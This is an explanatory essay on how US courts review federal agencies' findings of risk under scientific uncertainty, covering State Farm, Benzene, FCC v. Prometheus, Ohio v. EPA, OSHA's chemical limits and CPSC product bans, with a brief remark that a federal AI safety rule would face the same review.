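# How courts review agencies' findings of risk when the science is uncertain, and what that means for an AI safety rule

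## What does a court ask when an agency's finding of risk is challenged?

In the United States, Congress leaves much of the regulation of danger to federal agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits air pollution, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars, and other agencies regulate workplaces, medicines and consumer products. Their rules often depend on judgments about questions that science cannot yet settle, such as how many people a chemical will harm or whether a safety device will work once it is in every car. Companies, states and individuals who object to a rule can ask a federal court to set it aside, and judges must then decide whether the agency's evidence and reasoning were good enough. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the basic terms of this judicial review for nearly every federal agency. Courts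 would review a federal rule on AI safety on the same terms, unless Congress wrote special ones for it.

A court asks whether the agency reasoned its way from the evidence to its decision, rather than deciding for itself how dangerous something is. This default test is called arbitrary-and-capricious review because the APA tells courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". (Some statutes require "substantial evidence" instead, meaning enough evidence that a reasonable mind could accept the finding.) The wording lets a judge read an agency's explanation generously or go through it line by line, and many rules that would survive a generous reading would fail a close one.

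### How a rule comes about, and who may sue over it

A rule starts with a statute, because an agency has only the powers Congress has given it. The best-known case in the field, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), involved a 1966 law that told the Secretary of Transportation to issue safety standards for cars. The Secretary delegated the job to NHTSA. When NHTSA wants a new standard, it publishes a proposal and invites comments, and carmakers, insurers, doctors or anyone else can send in data and objections. The agency considers these and publishes a final rule with its reasons. This procedure is called notice-and-comment rulemaking, or informal rulemaking, and it can be slow. The requirement at issue in *State Farm* went through about 60 rulemaking notices, in which officials imposed it, amended it, withdrew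 it, brought it back and withdrew it again.

Once the rule is final, opponents can challenge it in court. Some statutes send them directly to a federal court of appeals with a petition for review; otherwise they start in a district court. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) describes the main requirements for bringing a suit. A plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of its own, actual or imminent, that the agency's action caused and a court order would probably remedy. The action must be final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and the action has legal consequences. The plaintiff must also sue on time. Many statutes set their own deadlines, and where they don't, a plaintiff has six years. The Supreme Court held in *Corner Post* (2024) that this period starts when the rule first injures the plaintiff,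 so a company founded long after a rule became final can still challenge it.

To have standing, a challenger must show an injury. A carmaker that must redesign its cars has an obvious one, but people who think a rule is too weak often struggle to show one, because the danger they fear may never reach them personally. The challengers in *State Farm* wanted more regulation, but they were insurance companies with money at stake in car crashes.

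### The record, and the reasons the agency gave

Judges review the rule on the administrative record, which consists of the studies, data, comments and explanations the agency had when it decided. The Supreme Court required this in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute over a highway through a park. The justices did not have the record, so they sent the case back for a lower court to review the decision on the full record. *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (Bolinder, 2026), a history and defence of deferential review by a law professor at Liberty University, gives a practical reason for excluding later material, which is that no agency would ever finish a decision if new material could always reopen it.

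Under a related principle, known as the Chenery principle, a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. It comes from a dispute between the Chenery Corporation and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had blocked certain share dealings on the ground that the general law of fiduciary duty forbade them. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that the SEC had misread that law. The SEC might have had the power to forbid the dealings under its own regulatory authority, but it had not relied on that authority, and the justices would not supply that reason for it. The SEC reconsidered, reached the same result under its own powers, and won when the case returned in 1947.

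Under the *Chenery* principle, a court judges a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. An agency may therefore be right about a danger and still lose, because the best argument for its rule appears only in its lawyers' brief, or because the best study came out after the agency acted. But judges will uphold a poorly written decision if they can make out how the agency reached its conclusion.

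### Fact, law and policy, and what the odds have to do with it

A challenge to a safety rule usually mixes questions of law, fact and policy. With seatbelts, for example, whether the 1966 law allowed NHTSA to weigh cost against safety is a question of law. Whether drivers would leave an automatic belt attached is a question of fact, or at least a forecast about one. Whether a small rise in belt use would be worth a billion dollars is a question of policy. Judges answer the legal question themselves, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) they do so without deferring to the agency's reading of the statute. They still defer on fact and policy, accepting the agency's judgment because the agency is better placed to make one. Arbitrary-and-capricious review applies to these questions of fact and policy, and under it a court checks the agency's work without redoing it.

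Forecasts of harm also differ in how much anyone knows about the odds. Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Car crashes overall are close to pure risk. They killed 46,300 Americans in 1982, and past totals give a fair idea of the next year's. At the other extreme is genuine or Knightian uncertainty, which *Thin Rationality Review* (Gersen and Vermeule 2016) describes as having no respectable basis for attaching probabilities to the outcomes. Experts can always give a number anyway. In an example the paper borrows from the social theorist Jon Elster, a political scientist could state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Such numbers also vary with how the expert is asked.

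Most regulatory problems fall between those two extremes. Toxicologists may know what a high dose of a chemical does to animals but have to extrapolate to what a low dose does to people. A judge can check whether the agency got the odds right if they are known, but if they are not, the evidence may be compatible with several different rules, and the agency has to make a choice that the record cannot settle. The difficulty for a court is telling whether the agency honestly reached that point or stopped looking for evidence too soon.

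### State Farm and the missing airbags

The Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all cars in 1967, but too few people wore them. Officials therefore turned to passive restraints, which protect occupants without requiring them to do anything. These included airbags and automatic belts, which stay fastened to the door and close around the passenger. For a while officials also allowed an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until everyone had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned it in 1974. In 1976, the Secretary of Transportation suspended the passive-restraint requirement because he expected the public to resist it. His successor reinstated it within months, with the requirement taking effect in stages between model years 1982 and 1984. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA estimated at the time that passive restraints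 could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA withdrew the whole requirement because manufacturers' plans had changed, though its view of the technology had not. In 1977 it had assumed that manufacturers would put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981 they planned automatic belts for about 99%, and owners could detach most of these belts once and leave them detached permanently. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use. It therefore considered a cost of around $1 billion unreasonable, and it thought a mandate that achieved so little might turn the public against safety rules in general.

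When the insurers' challenge reached the U.S. Supreme Court, both the industry and the government asked for a light touch. The manufacturers argued that withdrawing a rule should get the very forgiving review that courts give to an agency's refusal to act in the first place. The Court disagreed: withdrawal reverses a settled judgment, and the agency owes a reasoned explanation for it, whichever direction it moves in. The Department of Transportation argued that its decision needed only the bare rationality that the Constitution demands of a statute. The Court rejected that as well, in a footnote which has mattered ever since, because it means that agencies do not get the benefit of the doubt that Congress gets. Then came the passage that nearly every later challenge quotes. Normally, a decision is arbitrary if the agency

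- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- explained itself in a way that runs counter to the evidence before it; or
- reached a view so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor expertise could account for it.

The withdrawal failed most plainly on the second of these. If people would detach the belts, the obvious response was to stop counting detachable belts as compliance and require airbags, which NHTSA still regarded as effective. Its statement of reasons did not mention that option. In court, the industry's lawyers offered several objections to an airbag mandate, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the likely public reaction. Under *Chenery*, those objections came too late. The Court added that an agency need not examine every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA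 had to consider airbags because they were already one of the two ways to comply with the existing rule. All nine justices agreed on this part.

The detachable belts were a harder question, and the Court split five to four. NHTSA had field data from about 350,000 Volkswagen Rabbits with detachable automatic belts, where belt use averaged 84%, against 34% with manual belts. Use rose similarly in General Motors' 1978 and 1979 Chevettes, from 34% to 72%. NHTSA refused to extrapolate these figures to the whole country, because the cars had come with interlocks and their buyers were not typical. The 1980 Chevettes had no ignition interlock and still reached 70%, which weakens the interlock explanation. The majority nonetheless deferred to NHTSA on this point, because how far a field study generalises is just the kind of question on which judges should hesitate to intrude.

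But setting the studies aside left no direct evidence, and NHTSA still had to reason from what it did know. The majority thought the agency had overlooked inertia. A driver must fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, works until someone detaches it again. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, and there was reason to think automatic belts would lead them to wear belts much more often. NHTSA could conclude otherwise, but it had to address the point.

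The government and the manufacturers argued that "substantial uncertainty" about whether a rule would work was reason enough to withdraw it. The Court agreed in part. Data often fail to settle a regulatory question, and an agency may then use its judgment to act, or decline to act, without direct proof. But it may not justify its decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty". It must set out the available evidence, show what the Court called a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and ordinarily explain why it is deciding now instead of looking for more evidence first.

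Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought that NHTSA had done enough. Its explanation was "by no means a model", but it had said that belt use would rise only a little and that the gain was not worth the money. He added that there had been an election, and that a new administration may reasonably weigh costs and public resistance differently from the old one. Bolinder sides with him, saying that the majority applied the right test to belts but reached the wrong result. Their view has some merit. The inertia argument is a good one, but an expert agency might have considered it and found it unpersuasive, and the difference between not discussing an argument and not discussing it to the court's satisfaction can be very small. This criticism does not apply to the airbag half of the case.

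*State Farm* is also an easier case about uncertainty than its reputation suggests. Nobody doubted that seatbelts save lives when people wear them, and the majority contrasted this with disputes over workplace standards in which the health benefit was in question. Only human behaviour was uncertain, and the agency could have studied it. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA for further consideration without ordering it to reinstate the requirement. According to a later U.S. Department of Justice brief, the Secretary then required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986.

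### A lenient case and a strict one

Lawyers came to use *State Farm* as shorthand for hard-look review, the demanding form of arbitrary-and-capricious review in which judges examine an agency's reasoning closely for gaps. The Supreme Court has not always reviewed agencies this closely. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), it ruled unanimously for the agency, which had far less data than NHTSA had in *State Farm*.

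The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how many radio stations, television stations and newspapers one owner may hold in a local market. By law, it must review those limits every four years and drop the ones that no longer serve the public interest. In 2017 it repealed two and loosened a third, finding that the changes were not likely to harm ownership by women and minorities. A court of appeals in Philadelphia threw the decision out because the record did not support that finding. The FCC had admitted that its data had gaps and had repeatedly asked the public for better figures, but it received very little, according to The Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021). Objectors pointed to two studies that, they said, showed earlier relaxations had reduced minority and female ownership. The FCC had considered both and interpreted them differently.

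On that basis, the U.S. Supreme Court found that the FCC's forecast fell within a "zone of reasonableness". The justices observed that perfect data are rare in the daily work of government and that the APA puts agencies under no general duty to conduct or commission their own studies. *Justice Kavanaugh quietly rephrased the arbitrary-and-capricious standard in FCC v. Prometheus*, posted on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy the day of the decision, noted the Court's wording that agency action must be reasonable and reasonably explained, which is a shorter and gentler formula than the four grounds of 1983.

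The Court may have treated the FCC more leniently than NHTSA because the FCC had already looked for evidence, not because the Court had relaxed its review in general. In *State Farm* the majority expected an agency to justify acting before it had searched for more evidence. The FCC could do that because it had asked for evidence more than once and received almost none, while NHTSA had no such search to point to. Bolinder finds the same distinction in *FCC v. Fox* (2009), another decision on changes of policy, where the Court separated data that an agency could readily get from data that nobody could obtain. An agency that wants to rely on a lack of evidence is in a stronger position if the record shows how it tried to get that evidence.

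Three years later the Court ruled the other way, in a case about ozone that drifts across state lines. EPA had tightened its ozone standard in 2015, and each state then had to file a plan to meet the standard and comply with the part of the Clean Air Act that protects downwind states. EPA announced that it would reject more than 20 of these plans and proposed a single federal plan for all the states concerned. To choose the pollution controls, it calculated, for 23 states together, the point at which further spending would do little more to improve the air downwind. Commenters warned that this point might change if some states dropped out of the plan. Twelve states did drop out, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

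In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), a five-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court put the rule on hold while the litigation continued. The majority held that EPA had offered "no reasoned response" to the comment. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* explains that the majority worried that EPA could not say whether an analysis for 23 states would call for the same controls if the plan covered only one. EPA had added a clause to keep the plan in force for the remaining states if others left, but the majority thought the clause did not address whether the controls still made sense for those that stayed.

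Justice Barrett dissented, joined by the three liberal justices. They disagreed with the majority partly about whether anyone had made the objection. The Clean Air Act requires challengers to raise a point with some specificity during the comment period, and Lienke notes in a Yale Law Journal essay that the dissenters did not think the commenters had done so. Barrett also complained, in a passage that Common Dreams reproduced, that the majority had relied on an "underdeveloped theory" and granted emergency relief without fully engaging with a "voluminous record". The ruling was provisional and decided only that the challengers would probably win. Even so, it shows that a single comment can hold up a rule with years of technical work behind it.

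Observers had expected the conservative justices to take the interpretation of statutes away from agencies and, in return, defer more to their policy judgments. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review*, a blog post from the day of the ruling, describes this theory. *Prometheus* fitted it, but *Ohio* did not. Nor did two earlier cases in which the Court struck down actions of the first Trump administration as arbitrary. One was the attempt to end a programme that protected from deportation people brought to the country as children, and the other was the attempt to add a citizenship question to the census. The Yale Law Journal article *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021) examines both. One can reconcile all these cases by saying that judges forgive missing data more readily than missing explanation.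 That is true and useful to anyone drafting a rule, but an agency still cannot know in advance which of several thousand comments a court will later find important.

### Keeping the legal question apart

Two different questions can get mixed up in one case. Under *Overton Park*, a court first decides whether the agency acted within its legal authority, and then separately whether its choice was arbitrary. Bolinder argues that keeping these questions separate and in order matters more than ever since *Loper Bright*. In Bolinder's view, a court should first decide, without deference, what power the statute gives the agency, how far that power extends, and whether Congress could constitutionally delegate it. The court should then review the agency's use of its discretion very deferentially, stepping in only when a decision is unexplained or irrational.

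He fears that a judge who starts with the soft test may ask whether the agency's reading of the law was reasonable, rather than whether it was right, and so bring back the deference that *Loper Bright* abolished. He also fears the opposite mistake, in which a judge applies the strict test to policy as well and ends up making the policy.

In a finding of risk, it can be hard to separate the legal question from the agency's judgment about evidence, because words such as "significant" or "unreasonable" involve both. *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) gives some idea of how to separate what the court decides from what the agency decides. A statute allowed EPA to regulate power-plant emissions if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and EPA had put off considering cost. The Supreme Court held that the phrase required EPA to consider cost from the outset, but left the agency to decide how to account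 for it and whether to put every advantage and disadvantage into dollars.

### The case for a thinner review

Gersen and Vermeule, both professors at Harvard Law School, think the whole culture around *State Farm* is a mistake. They see the case as an outlier that law professors love, and *Baltimore Gas*, a deferential ruling on nuclear waste from the same year, as a far better guide to what the Court does. They counted 64 cases from the Court's 1982 term to the time of writing in which the justices ruled on a claim that an agency had been arbitrary. Agencies lost five on that ground alone, which gives them a success rate of 92% if we exclude three more losses on arbitrariness combined with a statutory ground.

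The count is striking, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion they draw from it, for reasons they acknowledge. Agencies that expect strict judges prepare better rules, and then win. The Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, can decline to take an agency's weak cases there. A high success rate could therefore mean that review is lenient, or that it is demanding and agencies and the government's lawyers have learned to satisfy it. The count also ends before the census, immigration and ozone decisions.

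Their argument from principle does not depend on the numbers. Agencies have limited time, money and information, so they may be unable to compare all the feasible policies, pick the best and explain why it is best, as lawyers tend to imagine a rational agency does. Some of what agencies' experts know is tacit and hard to convey to a judge with no training in the field. Under genuine uncertainty, there may also be no best policy to find. An agency could then guard against the worst outcome (decision theorists call this maximin), bet on the best one (maximax), or take a position in between, and the theory of rational choice gives no basis for choosing among these. Their conclusion is that reason alone does not require caution, though a statute can.

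Gersen and Vermeule use the example of the flat-tailed horned lizard. The Secretary of the Interior had to decide whether to list it as a threatened species, but no reliable data existed on how many there were. The record did not support a finding that the population was viable or that it was not, so neither decision could satisfy a court that demanded a reason to prefer it to its opposite. If judges insist on such a reason, they can strike down each answer in turn, indefinitely. If they choose for themselves, their choice is no better founded than the agency's. Gersen and Vermeule's test for these cases is whether the objection would apply equally to the reverse decision. If it would, the court should defer. The agency still has a second-order reason for acting, because the law required it to decide.

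This thin review still forbids a decision with no reasons of any kind behind it. Agencies sometimes fail even this easy test. Immigration officials lost in *Judulang v. Holder* (2011) because they had made a person's eligibility for relief from deportation depend on a comparison between two parts of the statute that had nothing to do with whether that person ought to stay. NHTSA's silence on airbags would presumably fail too, but its view of detachable belts would probably survive. Thin review is also meant to remove extra procedural burdens such as a strict duty to answer comments, as in *Ohio*.

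Gersen and Vermeule argued that where a statute is silent or unclear, the agency decides which factors are relevant. They based this on the doctrine of deference to agencies' readings of statutes, which the Court overruled in *Loper Bright*. Judges now decide for themselves what Congress wanted an agency to consider. The argument about uncertainty does not need that doctrine, but it is narrower than it may seem. It applies only once the evidence has run out, and agencies have an interest in saying so early. In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, Vermeule (2015) even says that an agency might rationally flip a coin under genuine uncertainty, but he would still have courts make sure that the agency first invested enough resources. The majority in *State Farm* took a similar position when it asked why NHTSA had given up on automatic belts without looking for more evidence.

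## How large must a risk be before an agency may regulate it?

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that regulates workplace safety, wanted to cut workers' exposure to benzene, a solvent and fuel ingredient that causes leukaemia at high doses. Nobody knew how many workers it harmed at the low doses OSHA's rule would forbid. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which lawyers call *Benzene*, the Supreme Court struck down the rule because OSHA had not first found that those doses posed a "significant risk". That threshold comes from the wording of OSHA's statute, so it does not automatically bind agencies whose statutes use other terms, such as "unreasonable risk" or "ample margin of safety".

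### From 10 parts per million to 1

In 1971 OSHA adopted an existing national standard of 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air (ppm), averaged over an eight-hour day. Government researchers thought this was low enough to prevent the non-cancerous blood diseases that benzene causes. Over the next few years, studies of heavily exposed workers established that benzene also causes leukaemia. At two factories in Ohio, for example, researchers found at least five times the expected rate. In February 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm.

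OSHA had very little evidence about leukaemia at or below the old limit. Its only direct evidence was a Dow Chemical Company study that found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where the researchers expected 0.2. The three seemed never to have breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. But the researchers declined to treat this as proof, because the three had probably worked with other suspected carcinogens and there were no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure to benzene.

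OSHA filled the gap by assuming that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise. It also read its statute as requiring the lowest feasible limit for industry whenever no safe level was known. These two positions made evidence about the risk at 10 ppm almost irrelevant. When OSHA proposed the rule, it asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit but did not ask whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

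An industry witness extrapolated from studies of heavily exposed workers and estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years in a workforce of about 30,000. OSHA replied that the exposure data were too poor for such a calculation, and that it had to choose the most protective feasible limit in any case. OSHA estimated that the rule would require about $266 million of investment, up to $205 million in first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that. The rule would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers.

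### "Safe" and "risk-free"

The dispute centered on two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. One defines a workplace standard as a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The other directs the Secretary of Labor, when regulating toxic materials, to set the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible" and on "the best available evidence", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health, even after a working lifetime of exposure.

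The government relied on the second provision and treated the definition as having little or no force. Industry argued that the two provisions together required OSHA to show that a rule's benefits were roughly in line with its costs. Justice Stevens, who wrote the lead opinion, rejected both positions. He held that the definition applies to every permanent standard, and that a workplace is not "unsafe" merely because it carries some risk. Few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk. OSHA therefore had to find a significant risk of material harm before it could ask what was feasible.

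Stevens's best argument was that OSHA's theory reached too far. Government researchers had listed 2,415 substances as potential workplace carcinogens. If any dose of any carcinogen justified the strictest feasible limit, OSHA could impose enormous costs across American industry for little or no benefit. Stevens doubted that Congress had meant to give it that power, and he added that such an open-ended grant might be unconstitutional. He also pointed out that OSHA had not followed its own theory. It required medical examinations only above 0.5 ppm, largely because examining people below that level would cost too much for the benefit.

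The 1981 law-journal comment *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances* called the result "lengthy and confusing", and the votes help explain why. Chief Justice Burger and Justice Stewart joined all of Stevens's opinion. Justice Powell joined most of it, including the requirement of a significant risk, but not the part on how OSHA must prove one. Justice Rehnquist agreed only that the rule should be struck down, and four justices dissented. So three of the nine justices supported the passages about the size of a risk that lawyers quote most often.

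### One in a billion and one in a thousand

OSHA had warned that if it had to prove a significant risk, it would have to wait for workers to die. Stevens disagreed, writing that the requirement is not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA need not calculate the exact probability of harm. If the odds are one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water will give someone fatal cancer, he wrote, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it.

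These examples differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between them. He agreed with the dissent that this is largely a policy choice. OSHA came to use the higher figure as a working convention, measured as one extra death per thousand workers over a working lifetime. But Stevens did not make one in a thousand a minimum, or specify the period over which to measure the risk.

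Even the industry witness's estimate was not trivial by that convention. Two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers comes to about one death per 2,000 workers over a 45-year career. Many of those workers were breathing far less than the legal limit of 10 ppm, so the risk to someone exposed at the limit would have been higher. OSHA rejected the witness's testimony, but might have based a finding of significant risk on it.

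Stevens also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which must show with substantial evidence that it is "at least more likely than not" that the exposure presents a significant risk. A risk is itself a probability, so this standard can produce odd results. If scientists see a 30% chance that a chemical kills one in ten of the workers who breathe it, and a 70% chance that it is harmless, the average risk is three in a hundred, or thirty times the one-in-a-thousand convention. Yet on a literal reading OSHA would lose, because the chemical is probably harmless. A court could avoid that result by treating the doubt about the chemical as part of the risk. Stevens did not say which reading is right, and the choice made no difference in *Benzene*, because OSHA had not made the required finding on either reading.

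Other parts of the opinion give agencies more latitude. OSHA may use conservative assumptions, "risking error on the side of overprotection", as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supports them. It may also use monitoring to check whether a limit is strict enough. For example, if OSHA could justify a limit of 5 ppm but suspected harm at lower levels, it could require medical tests for workers exposed at those levels and tighten the limit if the tests showed damage.

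OSHA lost because it had used its no-safe-level assumption to avoid making any estimate of the risk. An agency may assume that risk falls in proportion to dose and then estimate how many people will die at 10 ppm. OSHA came closest to an estimate when it said the benefits were "likely to be appreciable", which Stevens considered too little even if the evidence supported it.

### Rehnquist and Marshall

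Rehnquist thought Congress had never decided the question the justices were arguing about, which was whether to protect workers at almost any cost or to weigh statistical deaths against money. Congress had instead written "to the extent feasible", a phrase he called a "legislative mirage" because each member could see in it what he wanted. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its basic policy choices to an agency without a principle to guide them. Rehnquist would have struck down the toxic-materials provision wherever no safe level was known or feasible, leaving the choice to Congress. No other justice joined him.

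Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought Congress had already chosen to protect workers. Phrases like "reasonably necessary or appropriate" are routine in regulatory statutes, and the Court had never used one to override a more specific command. He also did not accept that OSHA had blindly applied a policy. The agency had held 17 days of hearings, heard 95 witnesses and gathered more than 50 volumes of exhibits, and had concluded that the danger justified the cost.

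Marshall's deeper objection was about dangers that nobody can yet measure. Leukaemia from benzene can take anywhere from 2 to more than 20 years to appear, and employers had rarely measured what their workers breathed, so OSHA could not get direct evidence about exposures between 1 and 10 ppm for the foreseeable future. If courts insisted on a number, he argued, OSHA would have to either do nothing or deceive the public with a calculation based on arbitrary assumptions. Workers would bear the risk of the uncertainty in the meantime.

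Stevens replied that OSHA had not shown that the risk was impossible to calculate, since it had rejected the industry estimate partly because it thought only absolute safety was acceptable. Powell would have let OSHA rely on the weight of expert opinion where no known method could give a reasonable number, but he thought, in what he called a close case, that the record did not support a finding even on that basis. Marshall noted with some relief that Powell and the four dissenters formed a majority against requiring a numerical estimate of risk in every case.

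### What OSHA did next

Marshall also correctly predicted that OSHA could issue exactly the same rule again if it reviewed the evidence and called the risk significant. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) reduced the limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm, with a short-term limit of 5 ppm, this time supported by a quantitative risk assessment. According to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in The Synergist, a magazine for industrial hygienists, the assessment predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new limit, ten times the one-in-a-thousand convention. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because it did not think industry could feasibly go lower, so feasibility can limit a rule even when the risk is significant.

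The delay lasted more than nine years. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, an epidemiological study, estimated that 9,600 American workers were exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm in that period, and another 370 to more than 10 ppm. Its three data sets gave estimates of the leukaemia deaths expected at 10 ppm that differed more than threefold. An agency can evidently be confident that a risk is large even when it has only a rough idea of its size.

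*Benzene* had left open whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits. The Supreme Court answered in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), known as *Cotton Dust*, a case about textile-mill dust that causes byssinosis, a disabling lung disease. The Court held that the Act does not require a cost-benefit analysis, and the Environmental Law Reporter (1981) read the opinion as suggesting that the Act may even forbid one. "Feasible" means capable of being done, technically and economically. So once OSHA has found a significant risk, it must reduce that risk as far as the affected industries can manage, even if the money might save more lives elsewhere. Powell had objected to that result in *Benzene*.

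Building a separate case for each chemical is slow. By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances, and most of its other limits dated from 1971. The agency calculated that at this pace it would need decades to review the chemicals already in use and would never catch up with new ones. So in 1989 it set limits for 428 substances in a single rule. It expected the rule as a whole to prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

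Industry groups sued, and so did the AFL-CIO, the national federation of trade unions, which thought many of the limits were too weak. In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court of appeals, struck down all 428 limits. The court held that OSHA could combine the limits in one rule but had to justify each limit separately. For most of the substances, OSHA had summarised studies and then declared the risk significant, without estimating it or explaining why the studies supported that particular limit. For bismuth telluride, it seemed to have relied on a single study that found almost no effects in animals at several times the new limit. For vegetable oil mist, it cited no studies.

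OSHA answered that scientists had no accepted models for estimating the risk from most substances that do not cause cancer. The judges were unconvinced, because OSHA had made such estimates before, for lead and for cotton dust. It had also applied safety factors, setting limits below the level at which studies showed harm, without explaining how it chose them. It had left in place some risks that it called significant, including 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers from vinyl bromide, saying it lacked the time to analyse them properly. It also had not shown that each industry could comply. It judged whether dry cleaners could afford a new limit on their main solvent by comparing their costs with the revenues of a group that included funeral homes and barber shops.

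OSHA resumed enforcing the older limits in March 1993, according to *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*, a National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration training page.

OSHA's rules for single substances did better. In 1996 it cut the limit for butadiene, a chemical used to make synthetic rubber, from 1,000 ppm to 1 ppm on the basis of animal and human data. In 2016 it limited silica, a mineral dust that damages the lungs, to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. JD Supra's *Is OSHA's New Silica Rule Dust in the Wind?* puts the reduction at 50% for general industry and 80% for construction and shipyards. OSHA had found that workers exposed at the old limits faced a significant risk. In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017), the D.C. Circuit, the federal court of appeals in Washington, upheld the lower limit and rejected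 all five of industry's challenges. The court ruled for the unions on only one point, that OSHA had not adequately explained why it left out protections for workers whom doctors advise to stop working around silica.

### Does the threshold favour well-studied dangers?

Critics can cite this history in support of Marshall's warning. Silica and cotton dust are old hazards with many known victims, and benzene was much better studied in 1987 than in 1978. Many of the 428 substances had no such record. A chemical can be as dangerous as benzene and stay lightly regulated because nobody has tracked the health of the workers who breathe it. The burden of proof may also discourage research, since a company that studies its own product might supply the evidence for a stricter limit.

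The reply is that Stevens's allowances already deal with this. OSHA may extrapolate from high doses to low ones, lean towards caution, and act without a precise probability. Where it suspects harm but cannot yet show a significant risk, it can collect evidence through medical testing. It had occasion to do so with cottonseed mills, for which the evidence of lung disease came from foreign workers with very high exposures. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the medical experts unanimously recommended medical surveillance, partly to find out how large the risk was.

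The reply is correct for benzene, because the 1 ppm limit survived once OSHA had done the calculation. The 1992 decision is also weaker evidence for the critics than it looks, because poor data were only part of OSHA's problem. The agency failed to explain its limits even for substances whose risks it had estimated.

But an agency can use these allowances only if it has some evidence to start from. OSHA could extrapolate for benzene because workers had already died at higher doses. It could not do that for a chemical that nobody had studied at any dose, and a cautious assumption needs reputable science behind it. Medical testing helps with diseases that develop slowly and leave early signs, but much less with sudden harm. The Eleventh Circuit also read the allowances narrowly, treating testing as the proper course for an agency that wants a stricter limit than even a cautious reading of the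 evidence supports.

Congress can remove the difficulty by requiring manufacturers to prove that their products are safe, so that they do not benefit from a lack of studies. Stevens noted that Congress had done this for pesticides, where the manufacturer must show that a product already on sale is still safe.

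## Why have courts struck down product bans for thin evidence?

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in 1972, can ban a product or set a safety standard for it only if substantial evidence supports a finding of "unreasonable risk" of injury. Courts have set aside its rules on swimming-pool slides, foam insulation and small magnets for failing that test. The judges accepted that the slides had paralysed people and that the foam had probably made some families ill. But the Commission had not shown how likely the harm was, or that its rule would do enough good to justify the cost.

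### Is substantial evidence a stricter test?

The substantial-evidence test was developed for formal hearings, where witnesses face cross-examination and the agency decides on a closed record. Congress later attached it to several statutes that use the much looser notice-and-comment procedure. In OSHA's statute, this was a compromise between the Senate, which wanted informal rulemaking, and the House, which wanted formal hearings and the substantial-evidence test. The final Act combined the Senate's procedure with the House's test. In *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), a D.C. Circuit decision on OSHA's asbestos limits, Judge McGowan complained about having to deal with "the illogic of legislative compromise".

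His solution was to treat facts and policy choices differently. Where the record contains data that can settle a question, a court checks for substantial evidence. But some questions lie "on the frontiers of scientific knowledge". Asbestos dust had killed or disabled thousands of workers, yet nobody had reliable data on how much harm each level of exposure did, and the Secretary of Labor had to set a limit regardless. He chose a fairly low one, over employers' objections, because overexposure could be so harmful. McGowan regarded this as a policy choice between protecting workers too little and protecting them too much, which no evidence in the record could prove right or wrong. The agency still had to say openly that it was making such a choice and explain why. (*Benzene* later narrowed this freedom by requiring OSHA to find a significant risk first.)

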